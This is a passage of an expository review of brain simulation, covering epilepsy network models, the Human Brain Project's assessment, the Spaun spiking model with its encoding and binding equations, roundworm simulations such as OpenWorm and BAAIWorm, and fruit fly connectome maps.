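Here x_i is the activity of region i, usually several numbers, and dx_i/dt is how fast it changes. The function f describes how the region would behave by itself, and h_i is its excitability, or how readily it enters a seizure. The sum adds the influence of every other region j. The weight w_ij is the strength of the connection between regions i and j, taken from the scan. The function g describes how activity in one region affects the other, and G sets the overall strength of these influences.

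Suppose region A is excitable enough to start a seizure by itself, and region B isn't but is strongly connected to A. Electrodes may record seizures in both regions, although removing A could stop the seizures and removing B would leave their source in place. The model is meant to help researchers distinguish regions that start seizures from regions that seizures spread to. Researchers look for the excitability values that make simulated seizures resemble the patient's recordings. They can then disconnect a region in the model to see whether the seizures still start or spread.

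These equations don't represent individual neurons. If the model had 200 regions, each would stand for an average of 430 million neurons. This suits the medical purpose, because a surgeon only needs to know which region to remove. But, as with other brain models, a good match to the recordings doesn't prove that the model has identified the right region.

For that reason Viktor Jirsa, whose group developed the method, and his colleagues began a clinical trial called EPINOV in June 2019. It recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals to test whether the models help locate the origin of seizures and make surgery more successful. When Pipa and colleagues completed their assessment in July 2024, they still expected the results "for the next months". They nevertheless described the improvement in surgery as validated through the trial, which was premature because the trial had not yet shown that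 patients do better.

### The official assessment and the critics

The Commission's panel of five experts, Pipa and colleagues, found that the project had "achieved impressive results" and changed several fields of brain research and technology. They praised the atlas, the simulation platforms and the epilepsy models, and counted 92 patent filings and 12 new companies. The project had exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. The panel also considered that the project had responded fully to the mediators' scientific and organisational recommendations.

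The scientists Nature interviewed in 2023 were much less satisfied. Yves Frégnac, by then both a member and a critic of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist at Göttingen who had left after signing the open letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who had also signed, thought the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, was more sympathetic. He defended large-scale data gathering and called EBRAINS a valuable tool.

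The two sides judged the project by different goals. Pipa and colleagues saw its objective as developing a shared computing infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, analyse and model data, and EBRAINS meets that description. Wolf and Hansel wanted new knowledge of how the brain works. Nature's reporter wrote that the project had not achieved another goal, simulating the whole human brain.

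The project's own documents support both readings. The panel's objective is close to the one in the launch release, but the original grant proposal also aimed to emulate the brain's computational capabilities. The panel quotes that aim but doesn't use it to measure success. Its figures for users and patents show that people found the tools worth using, but not how accurate the simulations were. The panel was also reviewing the programme on behalf of the institution that had paid for most of it, although the report reflects only the panel's own views.

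Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who wasn't part of the project, doubted that it would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the funding depended on that goal, so it is hard to justify setting the goal aside now that the money has been spent.

### Whole-brain simulation and cognition

The project produced simulations of the whole human brain, but only coarse ones of the kind that The Virtual Brain runs. These models can cover every region, but they do not meet the minimal criteria for an emulation because they contain no individual neurons or synapses. The simulation that Markram had described, with every cell included, did not exist when the project ended in September 2023. In its final report, the project still referred to "the original aim of large-scale, detailed brain simulations on future exascale supercomputers".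 Those computers were also late, as the project expected Europe's first exascale machine, JUPITER at Jülich, in 2024, and simulations ran on it only after the project had ended.

A cell-level model of a human brain needs wiring data as well as more computing power, and the atlas doesn't map connections at the level of synapses. Markram planned to predict the missing connections from rules, which would have produced a typical brain rather than a particular one, as it had for the rat.

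The project had several small successes in modelling cognition, using separate models. One group modelled a circuit between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. The model combined a map of the space with a map of the task, and learned to alternate between places in a memory task. Others trained a simulated robot hand to turn objects over in its grip, or gave robots an artificial cerebellum to control their movements. In 2010 the founders had written that a biologically detailed model able to steer around obstacles or remember the place of a reward would be a major breakthrough. The project made some progress toward that modest milestone, though some of these models were abstract accounts of what a circuit does rather than detailed copies of its cells.

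These models didn't combine into anything like the virtual brain in Markram's test, which was to live in a simulated body and learn new skills. Despite their praise, Pipa and colleagues wrote that linking the brain's microscopic workings to behaviour was "still in its early phase". The project's teams had not joined up their work either. Jirsa told Nature in the final months that the neurorobotics group still had "zero link" to the groups working on patients.

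## Spaun, a brain model built to perform cognitive tasks

Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network) is a model of about 2.5 million spiking neurons that takes in images of digits and letters and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada published it in Science in November 2012. Spaun has about 80 times as many neurons as Blue Brain's 2015 circuit, though Spaun's neurons are far simpler. A human brain has about 34,000 times as many neurons as Spaun.

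Eliasmith's group worked in the opposite direction from Blue Brain, which simulated a piece of cortex from laboratory measurements and then observed what it did. The group chose tasks that people can do, decided what computations the tasks required, assigned each computation to a brain area that seems to perform it, and then worked out how neurons could carry it out. Larger simulations already existed, including one of 100 billion neurons, but Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, objected that none of them connected neural activity to a variety of specific behaviours. The University of Waterloo, in *Waterloo researchers build giant brain* (2012), therefore claimed the record for the largest simulation of a "functioning" brain.

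### How a group of neurons represents a vector

Spaun represents images, numbers, memories and arm movements as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A method called the Neural Engineering Framework translates between these vectors and the spikes of a group of neurons. The paper's supplement, also titled *A large-scale model of the functioning brain*, gives the equations. The first describes how neuron i responds when its group represents the vector x:

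a_i(x) = G_i[α_i (e_i · x) + J_i]

Here a_i is the neuron's activity and e_i is its preferred direction, the vector for which it fires most strongly. The dot product e_i · x multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, so it is large when x points in the preferred direction. The gain α_i sets how sensitive the neuron is, and J_i is a constant background current. G_i converts the total current into spikes, and Spaun uses the leaky integrate-and-fire rule for this step. The idea of a preferred direction comes from experiments on motor cortex, where many neurons fire most when the arm moves in a particular direction.

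To read the vector back, the method gives each neuron a decoder d_i and adds up the decoders, weighted by activity:

x̂ = Σ_i a_i(x) d_i

The estimate x̂ should be as close as possible to x. The team therefore chose the decoders that minimise the squared error over the whole range of vectors that the group might have to represent:

E = ½ ∫ [x − Σ_i a_i(x) d_i]² dx

This is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly from a sample of vectors. The team never needed more than 5,000 samples for a group.

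Two neurons can illustrate the principle for a single number x between −1 and 1. Suppose one neuron fires 50 + 50x times a second and the other 50 − 50x times. Multiplying these rates by decoders of 0.01 and −0.01 and adding the results gives exactly x. When x is 0.4, the neurons fire 70 and 30 times a second, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Real response curves are nonlinear and spikes are discrete, so Spaun needs many neurons per group and still makes small errors.

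The same decoders determine the connections between groups. Neuron j in a second group needs an input of α_j (e_j · x) to represent the same vector. Replacing x with its estimate gives the weight of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j:

ω_ij = α_j (e_j · d_i)

To make the second group represent a function of x, such as its square, the team replaces x with f(x) in the error formula and solves for new decoders. A group whose output feeds back into itself can hold a vector after the input ends, and Spaun's working memory works this way. The memory's contents fade over about five seconds.

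The synapses also smooth the signal, because the current from each spike takes time to die away. The team took the time constants for this decay from laboratory measurements. The model uses four, between 8 and 50 milliseconds, one for each type of neurotransmitter receptor it includes.

### Storing the list "3, 7"

Spaun passes around vectors called "semantic pointers", which are compressed versions of larger vectors. Its visual system reduces a 784-pixel image to a vector of 50 numbers, and similar images produce similar vectors. The model then maps each image's vector to another one that stands for the concept, such as THREE.

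Simply adding THREE to SEVEN would store both digits but lose their order. Spaun therefore binds each digit to a vector for its position, using an operation called circular convolution. For vectors of n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1,

(a ⊗ b)_k = Σ_j a_j b_(k−j)

where the index k − j wraps around, so −1 means the last entry. The memory of the list is a single vector:

M = P1 ⊗ THREE + P2 ⊗ SEVEN

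The model obtains each position vector from the one before it, so P2 = P1 ⊗ P1.

Here is an example with five entries per vector and values chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Let P1 be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Binding a vector to P1 then moves every entry one place to the right, with the last going to the front. P2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which moves every entry two places. If THREE is (2, 0, 1, 0, −1) and SEVEN is (0, 2, −1, 1, 0), then

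- P1 ⊗ THREE = (−1, 2, 0, 1, 0)
- P2 ⊗ SEVEN = (1, 0, 0, 2, −1)
- M = (0, 2, 0, 3, −1)

To recover the second item, the model binds M to the inverse of P2, which here moves every entry two places to the left and gives (0, 3, −1, 0, 2). This is SEVEN plus a scrambled version of THREE. Its dot product is 7 with SEVEN and −3 with THREE, so SEVEN is the better match, and the model can send the arm the command for writing a 7.

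Spaun's position vectors are random, so binding a digit to its position scrambles the digit's vector instead of just shifting it. Each additional item leaves another remnant in the memory, which makes long lists harder to recall.

The team built the number concepts in a similar way, with TWO equal to ONE ⊗ ADDONE, THREE equal to TWO ⊗ ADDONE, and so on. The model can count by repeatedly binding a number to ADDONE. It can also find the pattern in a sequence by calculating what turns each item into the next and averaging the results. It then applies the average to a new item. In the sequence 4, 3, 2, each step amounts to undoing ADDONE.

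### The model and its eight tasks

Spaun has one fixed eye, which receives images of 28 by 28 pixels, and one arm with simulated mass, length and inertia. Each image appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. The letter A and a number specify which of eight tasks comes next, and nobody alters the model between tasks.

Spaun's neurons represent about 20 brain areas. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, are the most important for switching tasks. In the list task, the model's basal ganglia respond to "A3" by directing each digit into a working memory in the prefrontal cortex. When a question mark appears, they redirect information so that the stored digits go to the motor areas one at a time.

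| Task | Example | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Redraw a handwritten 4 in the same style | Sample drawings |
| Digit recognition | Write down the digit in an image | 94% correct |
| Reward learning | Choose among three options with different odds | Choices followed the best option as it changed |
| List memory | 3 2 4 3 5 → 3 2 4 3 5 | 17 of 22 human averages within the model's 95% confidence intervals |
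| Counting | Start at 3 and count 2 → 5 | 419 milliseconds per count |
| Question answering | Which digit is fourth in 4 3 8 6? → 6 | No human data for comparison |
| Rapid variable creation | 0074 → 74; 0024 → 24; 0014 → 14 | An answer after 150 milliseconds |
| Pattern completion | 4 3 2; 8 7 6; 4 3 → 2 | 75% correct, adjusted to 88% |

These times are in simulated seconds. Each simulated second took about 2.5 hours to compute on two university computing clusters, so Spaun ran about 9,000 times more slowly than a living brain. Recalling a short list could take four simulated seconds, or ten hours of computing. The model needed about 24 gigabytes of memory, and the team had no other computers that could load it.

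### Comparing Spaun with people

The best behavioural evidence comes from list memory. The team generated 40 copies of Spaun with different random neurons and treated them as participants in an experiment. Like people, the copies recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. The team had set the rate at which memories fade using other human experiments, outside the eight tasks, and had not fitted the model to these results.

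Spaun's counting speed also falls within the human range of 344 ± 135 milliseconds per count, though it varies much less than people's does. In the reward task, one option was rewarded 72% of the time and the others 12%. The best option changed every 20 trials, and Spaun's choices shifted accordingly. For digit recognition, the team compared Spaun's 94% accuracy with about 98% for humans, but the human figure comes from a different set of handwritten digits.

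Spaun's result on the pattern task is its most striking and needs the most caution. The team modelled the task on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece from eight options. Eliasmith and colleagues report that Spaun scored 88% and people 89%, but Spaun produced the right answer in only 75% of 40 runs (95% confidence interval 60% to 88%). The team adjusted its score upward because Spaun has to write its own answer, which is harder than choosing one. They assumed that whenever Spaun was wrong, it would have narrowed the eight options to two and guessed correctly half the time, which gives 75% + 25% × 50% ≈ 88%.

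Some adjustment is fair, but no experiment supports this one. If Spaun had instead guessed among all eight options on those runs, its score would have been 78%. The human average also covers only five of the 36 matrices, the ones that depend on the kind of rule Spaun can find. Eliasmith wrote in *Building a Behaving Brain* that Spaun does about as well on this task as a person of average intelligence. That is a reasonable reading of the adjusted score on five problems, but it isn't a measurement of Spaun's intelligence. His group also built a separate model that takes the whole test, and reported that it matches average human performance.

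### What the designers supplied

Much of Spaun's ability came from its designers. They chose its subsystems and how information flows between them, and used least squares to calculate nearly all of the connection weights. They trained the visual system instead, on natural images and handwritten digits. While Spaun runs, its weights change only in the reward task. In the two pattern tasks, it uses the activity of its neurons to store what it has found.

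The team argues that a spike-based rule could have learned every part of the model, though much more slowly. It had shown this for several components separately. But the rule depends on an error signal, and the team concedes in the supplement that explaining how a brain could generate and direct such signals for a structure as complex as Spaun "remains a significant challenge".

Spaun also cannot learn a completely new task the way a person can learn a new card game from an explanation. Its designers have to add the task by changing the model. Adding the Raven-style task took only 900 neurons in the basal ganglia and the thalamus, because the cortical parts it needed were already there. Adding another working memory would take about 200,000.

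The design also helps with particular tasks. The number concepts are multiples of a single "add one" step, so the relation Spaun has to discover in 4, 3, 2 is already part of its number code. Spaun still has to work out which relation applies and use it on new digits. But its success is weak evidence about how a brain without a ready-made number code would come to find such patterns.

Spaun is biologically accurate only in outline. The connections between its areas agree with known anatomy, but those between individual neurons do not come from a connectome, so Spaun isn't an emulation by the minimal criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues. It covers about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that neuroscientists distinguish. Only the last stage of its visual system uses spiking neurons, which saves computation. The team's published counts of its synapses range from about 8 billion in 2016 to 60 billion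 in *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits* (Stewart and Eliasmith, 2014).

Spaun's activity resembles some recordings from animals. Neurons in its striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia, change their firing during the reward task much as a rat's do, and its working memory shows changes in rhythm similar to those in macaque monkeys. But Spaun's neurons fire faster and more regularly than real ones.

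### The case for starting from function

Eliasmith's main argument for this approach is that brains exist to control behaviour, so a model that doesn't see, remember, move or learn is hard to judge, however realistic its cells. He made this criticism of both the Human Brain Project and SyNAPSE, an IBM project that simulated very large numbers of simple neurons. In *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) added that such models often become bigger and more complicated without doing anything more interesting. He thinks extra complexity should make a model better at controlling its body.

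This gives brain simulation a way to tell whether a larger model is an improvement, which it otherwise lacks. Spaun makes specific predictions, so Frégnac and Laurent's complaint that the Human Brain Project had no biological hypotheses to test doesn't apply to it. Spaun predicts that as a list gets longer, the activity for a remembered digit will look less and less like the activity for that digit alone. A rival theory, in which each item has its own slot in memory, predicts no such change. Spaun also predicts that people answering questions about a list will make most of their mistakes on items in the middle, whether they are asked about a digit's identity or its position.

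Starting from function is also risky because the designer has to guess which computations the brain performs, and a wrong guess can still produce the right answers. Eliasmith replies that Spaun keeps the same parameters across all eight tasks, so nobody can have tuned them to suit one experiment. This is a good answer to concerns about overfitted parameters, but a weaker one to concerns about overfitted structure, because the team designed the subsystems with these tasks in mind. Neural recordings that could distinguish Spaun's kind of memory from slot-based memory would be stronger evidence than further matches to human scores.

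Henry Markram said Spaun is "not a brain model" because its neurons are so simple. Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) quoted him in *BioSpaun* and responded by putting more detailed neurons into parts of Spaun, each with 20 compartments and nine kinds of ion channel. With the new cells in the last visual area, the model still recognised 94% of digits. They then simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. Accuracy hardly changed with half the channels blocked but fell to 10%, the level expected by chance, with 72% blocked.

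They also replaced neurons in a frontal area that keeps track of the current task, and blocked about 20% of the ion channels there. When counting, the model often lost track of the task before it finished and gave no answer. When recalling a list, it began writing and then stopped. The original Spaun couldn't have shown how one change to the ion channels produces these two different failures. The researchers had not yet compared the result with living animals.

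BioSpaun doesn't settle whether a brain model needs such detailed neurons. Its performance held up after the change, which suggests that these tasks don't depend on simple neurons in particular. But the method accounts for each neuron's responses when it calculates the connection weights, so it should be able to preserve a chosen function with many kinds of neuron. The experiment can't show whether real brains use dendrites and ion channels for computations that the designers left out.

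### Spaun 2.0

Xuan Choo, who had worked on the original, rebuilt and enlarged the model for his doctorate. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a version with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks. A human brain has about 13,000 times as many neurons. The new version is more accurate than the original at list memory and at both pattern tasks. It can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and its arm can adapt to unfamiliar forces. According to Eliasmith, it sorts images into 1,000 categories, though less accurately than the best non-spiking networks, and all of its parts now use spiking neurons.

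The most important addition for cognition is the ability to follow instructions. *General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model* (Choo and Eliasmith, 2013) had described a smaller model, with 318,870 neurons, that carried out memorised rules such as "if you see a 1, push button A". Spaun 2.0 builds on that model and can use the result of one step in a later one. In Eliasmith's most complex demonstration, the model was shown 1 changing to 3 and 2 changing to 4, and inferred the rule "add two". It then answered a question about the second item in a list and added two to every item, writing 6, 9 and 4. Finally, it applied the rule to the position number it had been asked about, 2, and got 4.

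This partly overcomes the original's inability to take on new tasks, since a user can specify new combinations of steps without rebuilding the model. But the steps come from a small vocabulary that the designers supplied, and Spaun 2.0 cannot use an instruction outside it. In March 2023, Eliasmith was still presenting Spaun 2.0 as the world's largest functional brain model, while acknowledging that it was much simpler than a real brain. By then Applied Brain Research, a company he is involved in, was using the group's methods to develop commercial AI and hardware.

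## Simulating the roundworm's 302 neurons

Eliasmith's group calculated Spaun's connections to suit its tasks. A modeller can also start from an animal's measured connections and see what behaviour they produce. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the easiest animal to try this on. It is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, which biologists can identify from worm to worm. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has built a model that the field accepts as an emulation of the whole worm.

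Modellers mainly lack data on what the connections between the worm's neurons do. They have enough computing power, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, because ordinary consumer hardware can run a worm model.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

The 1986 map took 15 years to make. White's team sliced several worms, traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs, and combined the results into a single diagram. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly between cells. A major gap remained in the ventral cord, a bundle of nerve fibres along the belly, until *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* presented a nearly complete diagram in 2011. The researchers warned that wiring alone might not explain how a nervous system works.

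Most of the worm's neurons probably don't spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so the integrate-and-fire rule suits them poorly. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* instead gives each neuron one continuously changing voltage. A typical equation of this kind is

C · dV_i/dt = −g_L (V_i − E_L) − Σ_j g_ij (V_i − V_j) − Σ_j w_ij · s(V_j) · (V_i − E_ij)

Here V_i is the voltage of neuron i and C is its capacity to store charge. The first term is the leak, with strength g_L and resting voltage E_L. The second is the current through gap junctions, which have strengths g_ij and carry current from the cell with the higher voltage to the one with the lower. The third is the current through chemical synapses. Each synapse has a maximum strength w_ij, and s(V_j) rises from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron's voltage increases. The synapse pulls the receiving cell toward the voltage E_ij.

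A connectome shows which neurons have gap junctions or synapses between them, and the number and size of the contacts give a rough guide to their strength. It doesn't show a synapse's reversal potential, E_ij, so two synapses could look much the same under an electron microscope but have opposite effects. For example, if the receiving neuron is at −40 mV, a synapse with an E_ij of 0 mV raises its voltage, while an equally strong current through a synapse with an E_ij of −80 mV lowers it.

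Researchers also have patch-clamp recordings for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels. To make these recordings, they have to hold the animal still, cut through its tough outer layer and attach a fine glass electrode to a single cell. *Biophysical modeling of the whole-cell dynamics of C. elegans motor and interneurons* adds that experiments have explored only a few of the worm's circuits, including those for sensing chemicals, temperature and touch.

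The connectome also varies from worm to worm. Biologists have since mapped about ten more worms individually. Mostly the same neurons touch each other in every worm, but as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Nobody knows how much this variation matters for a simulation.

### OpenWorm

OpenWorm is an open collaboration started in 2011 to build the first detailed biophysical simulation of the worm. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues wrote in *OpenWorm* (2014) that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. When Sarma, Lee and colleagues published their overview, *OpenWorm* (2018), more than 90 people in 16 countries had contributed, and the project had no central source of funding.

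The simulation has two main parts. A program called c302 builds the neural model from the connectome, with neurons that range from integrate-and-fire to multi-compartment. A second program, Sibernetic, represents the body and the surrounding fluid or gel as a large number of particles. In the 2018 version, they worked together as follows:

1. The modellers set the voltage changes of the neurons by hand.
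2. c302 calculated the resulting electrical activity and calcium levels in the muscles.
3. Sibernetic turned the calcium levels into forces that contracted the muscles.
4. It then calculated how the body bent and moved, which researchers could compare with videos of real worms.

The simulated worm could make basic crawling and swimming movements, but its body sent no signals back to its neurons. It couldn't sense its own posture, touch or food, so nothing it encountered could change what it did. Because people had set the neurons' activity, its movement tested the simulated muscles and body but gave little evidence of whether the worm's wiring generates crawling.

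Sarma and colleagues wrote that the simulation could already run but that its level of detail was "inadequate for biological research". They still had to finish the ion channel models, and for channels without recordings they were borrowing data from similar channels in other animals. They next wanted to reproduce tap withdrawal, in which a worm backs away after a tap on its dish. This would require sensory feedback and a network that can switch from forward to backward crawling. In August 2026, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* still described the earlier models in OpenWorm's style as largely "open-loop", meaning they lack sensory feedback.

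Others have also used OpenWorm's tools. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) runs small worm circuits on a neuromorphic chip, using the same model-description language as c302.

### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao, Lei Ma and colleagues published in December 2024, adds the missing feedback. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model. Ma's institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulation of "the entire 302-neuron" system in its announcement, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. However, BAAIWorm's network has only 136 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues and to *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026). That is 45% of the worm's neurons, half the share a whole-brain model needs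 under the 90% threshold.

The team first modelled single cells, dividing each neuron into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and including 14 types of ion channel. It checked its models of five representative neurons against patch-clamp recordings, then assigned parameters to the other 131 by functional group.

The connectome determined which model neurons to link, through 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions, but not how strongly. An optimisation algorithm therefore adjusted properties such as the connections' strengths and delays until the network's activity resembled that of real worms, recorded by calcium imaging, which tracks many neurons at once through a fluorescent signal. The algorithm compared correlations, which measure on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two neurons' activity rises and falls together. The final mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error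 of about 0.28 per pair, so the match was only moderate. The team also didn't strictly match the synapses to the neurotransmitters that the real neurons use, so a connection that excites its target in the model may inhibit it in the worm.

Finally, the team put the network in a simulated body with 96 muscles, in simulated fluid with a food gradient. The local food concentration drives the sensory neurons, their signals pass through the network to 80 motor neurons, and the muscles contract. As the body moves, the concentration around it changes, which changes the next input to the sensory neurons. The simulated worm zigzags toward the food. Living worms can steer in a similar way, by comparing concentrations from one head swing to the next.

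The team fitted the model's connections to the recorded correlations, so matching them isn't independent evidence for the model. Zanichelli and colleagues count the movement toward food as a validation, but many different settings of 1,901 connections might produce such a simple outcome. The team also made predictions by removing the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model. In each case, the network's activity broke down and the simulated worm moved forward less well. This is a mild test, since most networks would work badly after losing a whole class of connections. A harder test would be to silence one neuron at a time in both the model and living worms.

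Qian and colleagues, some of whom helped create BAAIWorm, have since used its network to control a robot arm. They left the worm's synaptic strengths fixed and, for each task, trained one program to turn camera images into sensory input and another to turn motor-neuron activity into arm movements. The arm pushed a cup successfully in 18 of 20 trials, and in 15 or 16 when the team changed the lighting or otherwise disturbed the scene. Two standard robot-learning methods succeeded in between 0 and 14 trials under the same disturbances. Replacing the worm network with several common artificial networks removed the advantage.

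This is an intriguing engineering result, but it provides little evidence about worms. The researchers didn't test the same detailed neurons with shuffled connections, so the advantage could come from how the model cells respond over time rather than from the worm's wiring.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of the worm's wiring with its function. The Princeton team bred worms whose neurons respond to light and carry a fluorescent calcium sensor. They held each worm still, aimed a beam at a single neuron for a third to half a second, and watched the other neurons in the head. Every 30 seconds they moved on to another neuron. Data from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

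In 1,310 pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough for the team to call the two "functionally connected", though the signal could have reached it through other neurons. The test was strict, and results for many of the remaining pairs were inconclusive. But a large fraction of the pairs that are directly connected in the wiring diagram passed a separate test for having no functional connection.

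Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment to find out what responses the wiring should have produced. They took synaptic strengths from the connectome, estimated from gene expression whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and made common assumptions about timing. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, the predictions had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than assuming the average response for every pair.

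The team then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor. This suggests that better estimates of synaptic strength would not be enough to match the measurements, although the fit also relied on simplified equations.

Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses, because neurons can release peptides and other chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses agreed better with the wiring, though still poorly. Some of these chemical signals acted in less than a second, as fast as ordinary synapses might. They can also reverse a connection's apparent effect. For example, the temperature-sensing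 neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through the neurotransmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

The worms in the experiment were immobile and less active than normal, so some connections that seemed silent may work in a crawling worm. The same pair of neurons also often responded differently from trial to trial. Even so, the measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did, which is strong evidence that it contains information the wiring diagram lacks.

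Modellers have begun to test their simulations against the map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates the neurons of a model movement circuit one by one to produce a corresponding map. Without any input, the model's forward-crawling neurons settle at a higher level of activity than its reversal neurons. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* lists the Princeton recordings as primary data for validation. The worm makes more than 300 peptides, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation included them as of September 2025.

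### Recording the worm and predicting its activity

The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons at once, and nobody has recorded 90%. In 2023, Atanas and colleagues recorded around 150 head neurons in each of about 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm at 1.7 images a second. More recent work has improved either the speed or the coverage. *Measuring amount of computation done by C.elegans using whole brain neural activity* (2025) reached six images of the head a second in moving worms. *Symmetries and synchronization from whole-neural activity in C. elegans connectome* (2024) recorded neurons in the head together with motor neurons along the whole ventral cord, but only in immobilised worms. A crawling worm bends constantly, which makes it hard to keep track of each cell.

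Simeon and colleagues (2024) studied how well neural activity can be predicted from recordings alone. They pooled data from 284 worms, trained several kinds of artificial neural network on the first half of each recording, and tested them on the second half. The networks do not model ion channels, senses or a body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best networks predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds.

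More training data reduced the error, and in one type of network, doubling the data cut it by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. This is a long extrapolation from 284 worms, and, as with the zebrafish benchmark, a good forecast would not be an emulation.

Haspel and colleagues proposed a more ambitious measurement project in 2023. They want to stimulate every neuron systematically, work out how each one turns its inputs into outputs, and use the results to simulate all of the worm's behaviour. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments. By September 2025 they had not published detailed figures or a funding proposal.

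### Behaviours that models have not reproduced

More than one team has built a model of all 302 neurons. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* uses 302 multi-compartment neurons and 6,702 synapses from the connectome, so it appears to meet most of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal criteria for an emulation. But the researchers judge behaviour by neural activity, so a model can pass their test without moving a body through its surroundings. For example, they stimulate the neurons associated with forward crawling and count the behaviour as reproduced if most of the expected neurons become strongly active.

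Models with simulated bodies have so far shown a narrow range of movements. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines wiring, neural activity and body mechanics to look for the pathways behind particular behaviours. In the modelling package modWorm, which includes the full connectome and feedback from the body's posture, the simulated worm can crawl forward and backward, and it makes avoidance turns when the modellers time the stimuli suitably. BAAIWorm can steer toward food, but only while zigzagging forward.

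Neither OpenWorm nor BAAIWorm has reproduced the behavioural repertoire of a living worm. A living worm finds the temperature it prefers, alternates between long periods of roaming and of staying put, and sleeps while it moults. When its food disappears, it first searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely. Males leave food to look for mates.

Simulations of the roundworm haven't reproduced its ability to learn. Worms learn to prefer smells they have encountered with food and to avoid chemicals and temperatures they have encountered in bad conditions. To do the same, a model would need rules for how each connection changes with experience. A connectome can't provide those rules because it maps the connections at a single moment.

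## Simulating the fruit fly's brain from its wiring diagram

The adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has far more neurons than the roundworm, but models built from its connectome have predicted experimental results much better than the worm models have. This is probably the strongest advance in brain simulation since the early 2010s, though the successes so far mostly concern short, well-studied circuits, such as those that detect motion or connect taste to feeding.

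### Maps of the brain and nerve cord

Developers of early fly models had to guess the connections between neurons. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes a model of 20,089 neurons, with wiring predicted from images of individual cells. In 2020, Google and its partners released a human-checked map of half a female fly's brain, containing 25,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). In October 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented FlyWire, a map of a whole female brain.

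FlyWire doesn't include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move the legs. Two maps published in 2026 include the cord, one from a female fly (the Brain And Nerve Cord connectome, or BANC) and one from a male.

| Map | Published | Covers | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | October 2024 | Female brain | 140,000 | 50 million |
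| BANC | June 2026 | Female brain and nerve cord | about 166,000 | 36 million |
| Male map | September 2026 | Male brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million |

The BANC figures come from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). BANC's list of connections includes 172,433 cells, of which 6,404 carry labels such as glia, the brain's supporting cells. The number of synapses counted depends partly on the software that detects them. In BANC, the software found about 37 outgoing links per Kenyon cell, a neuron important for learning about smells, while an earlier whole-brain map had about 200.

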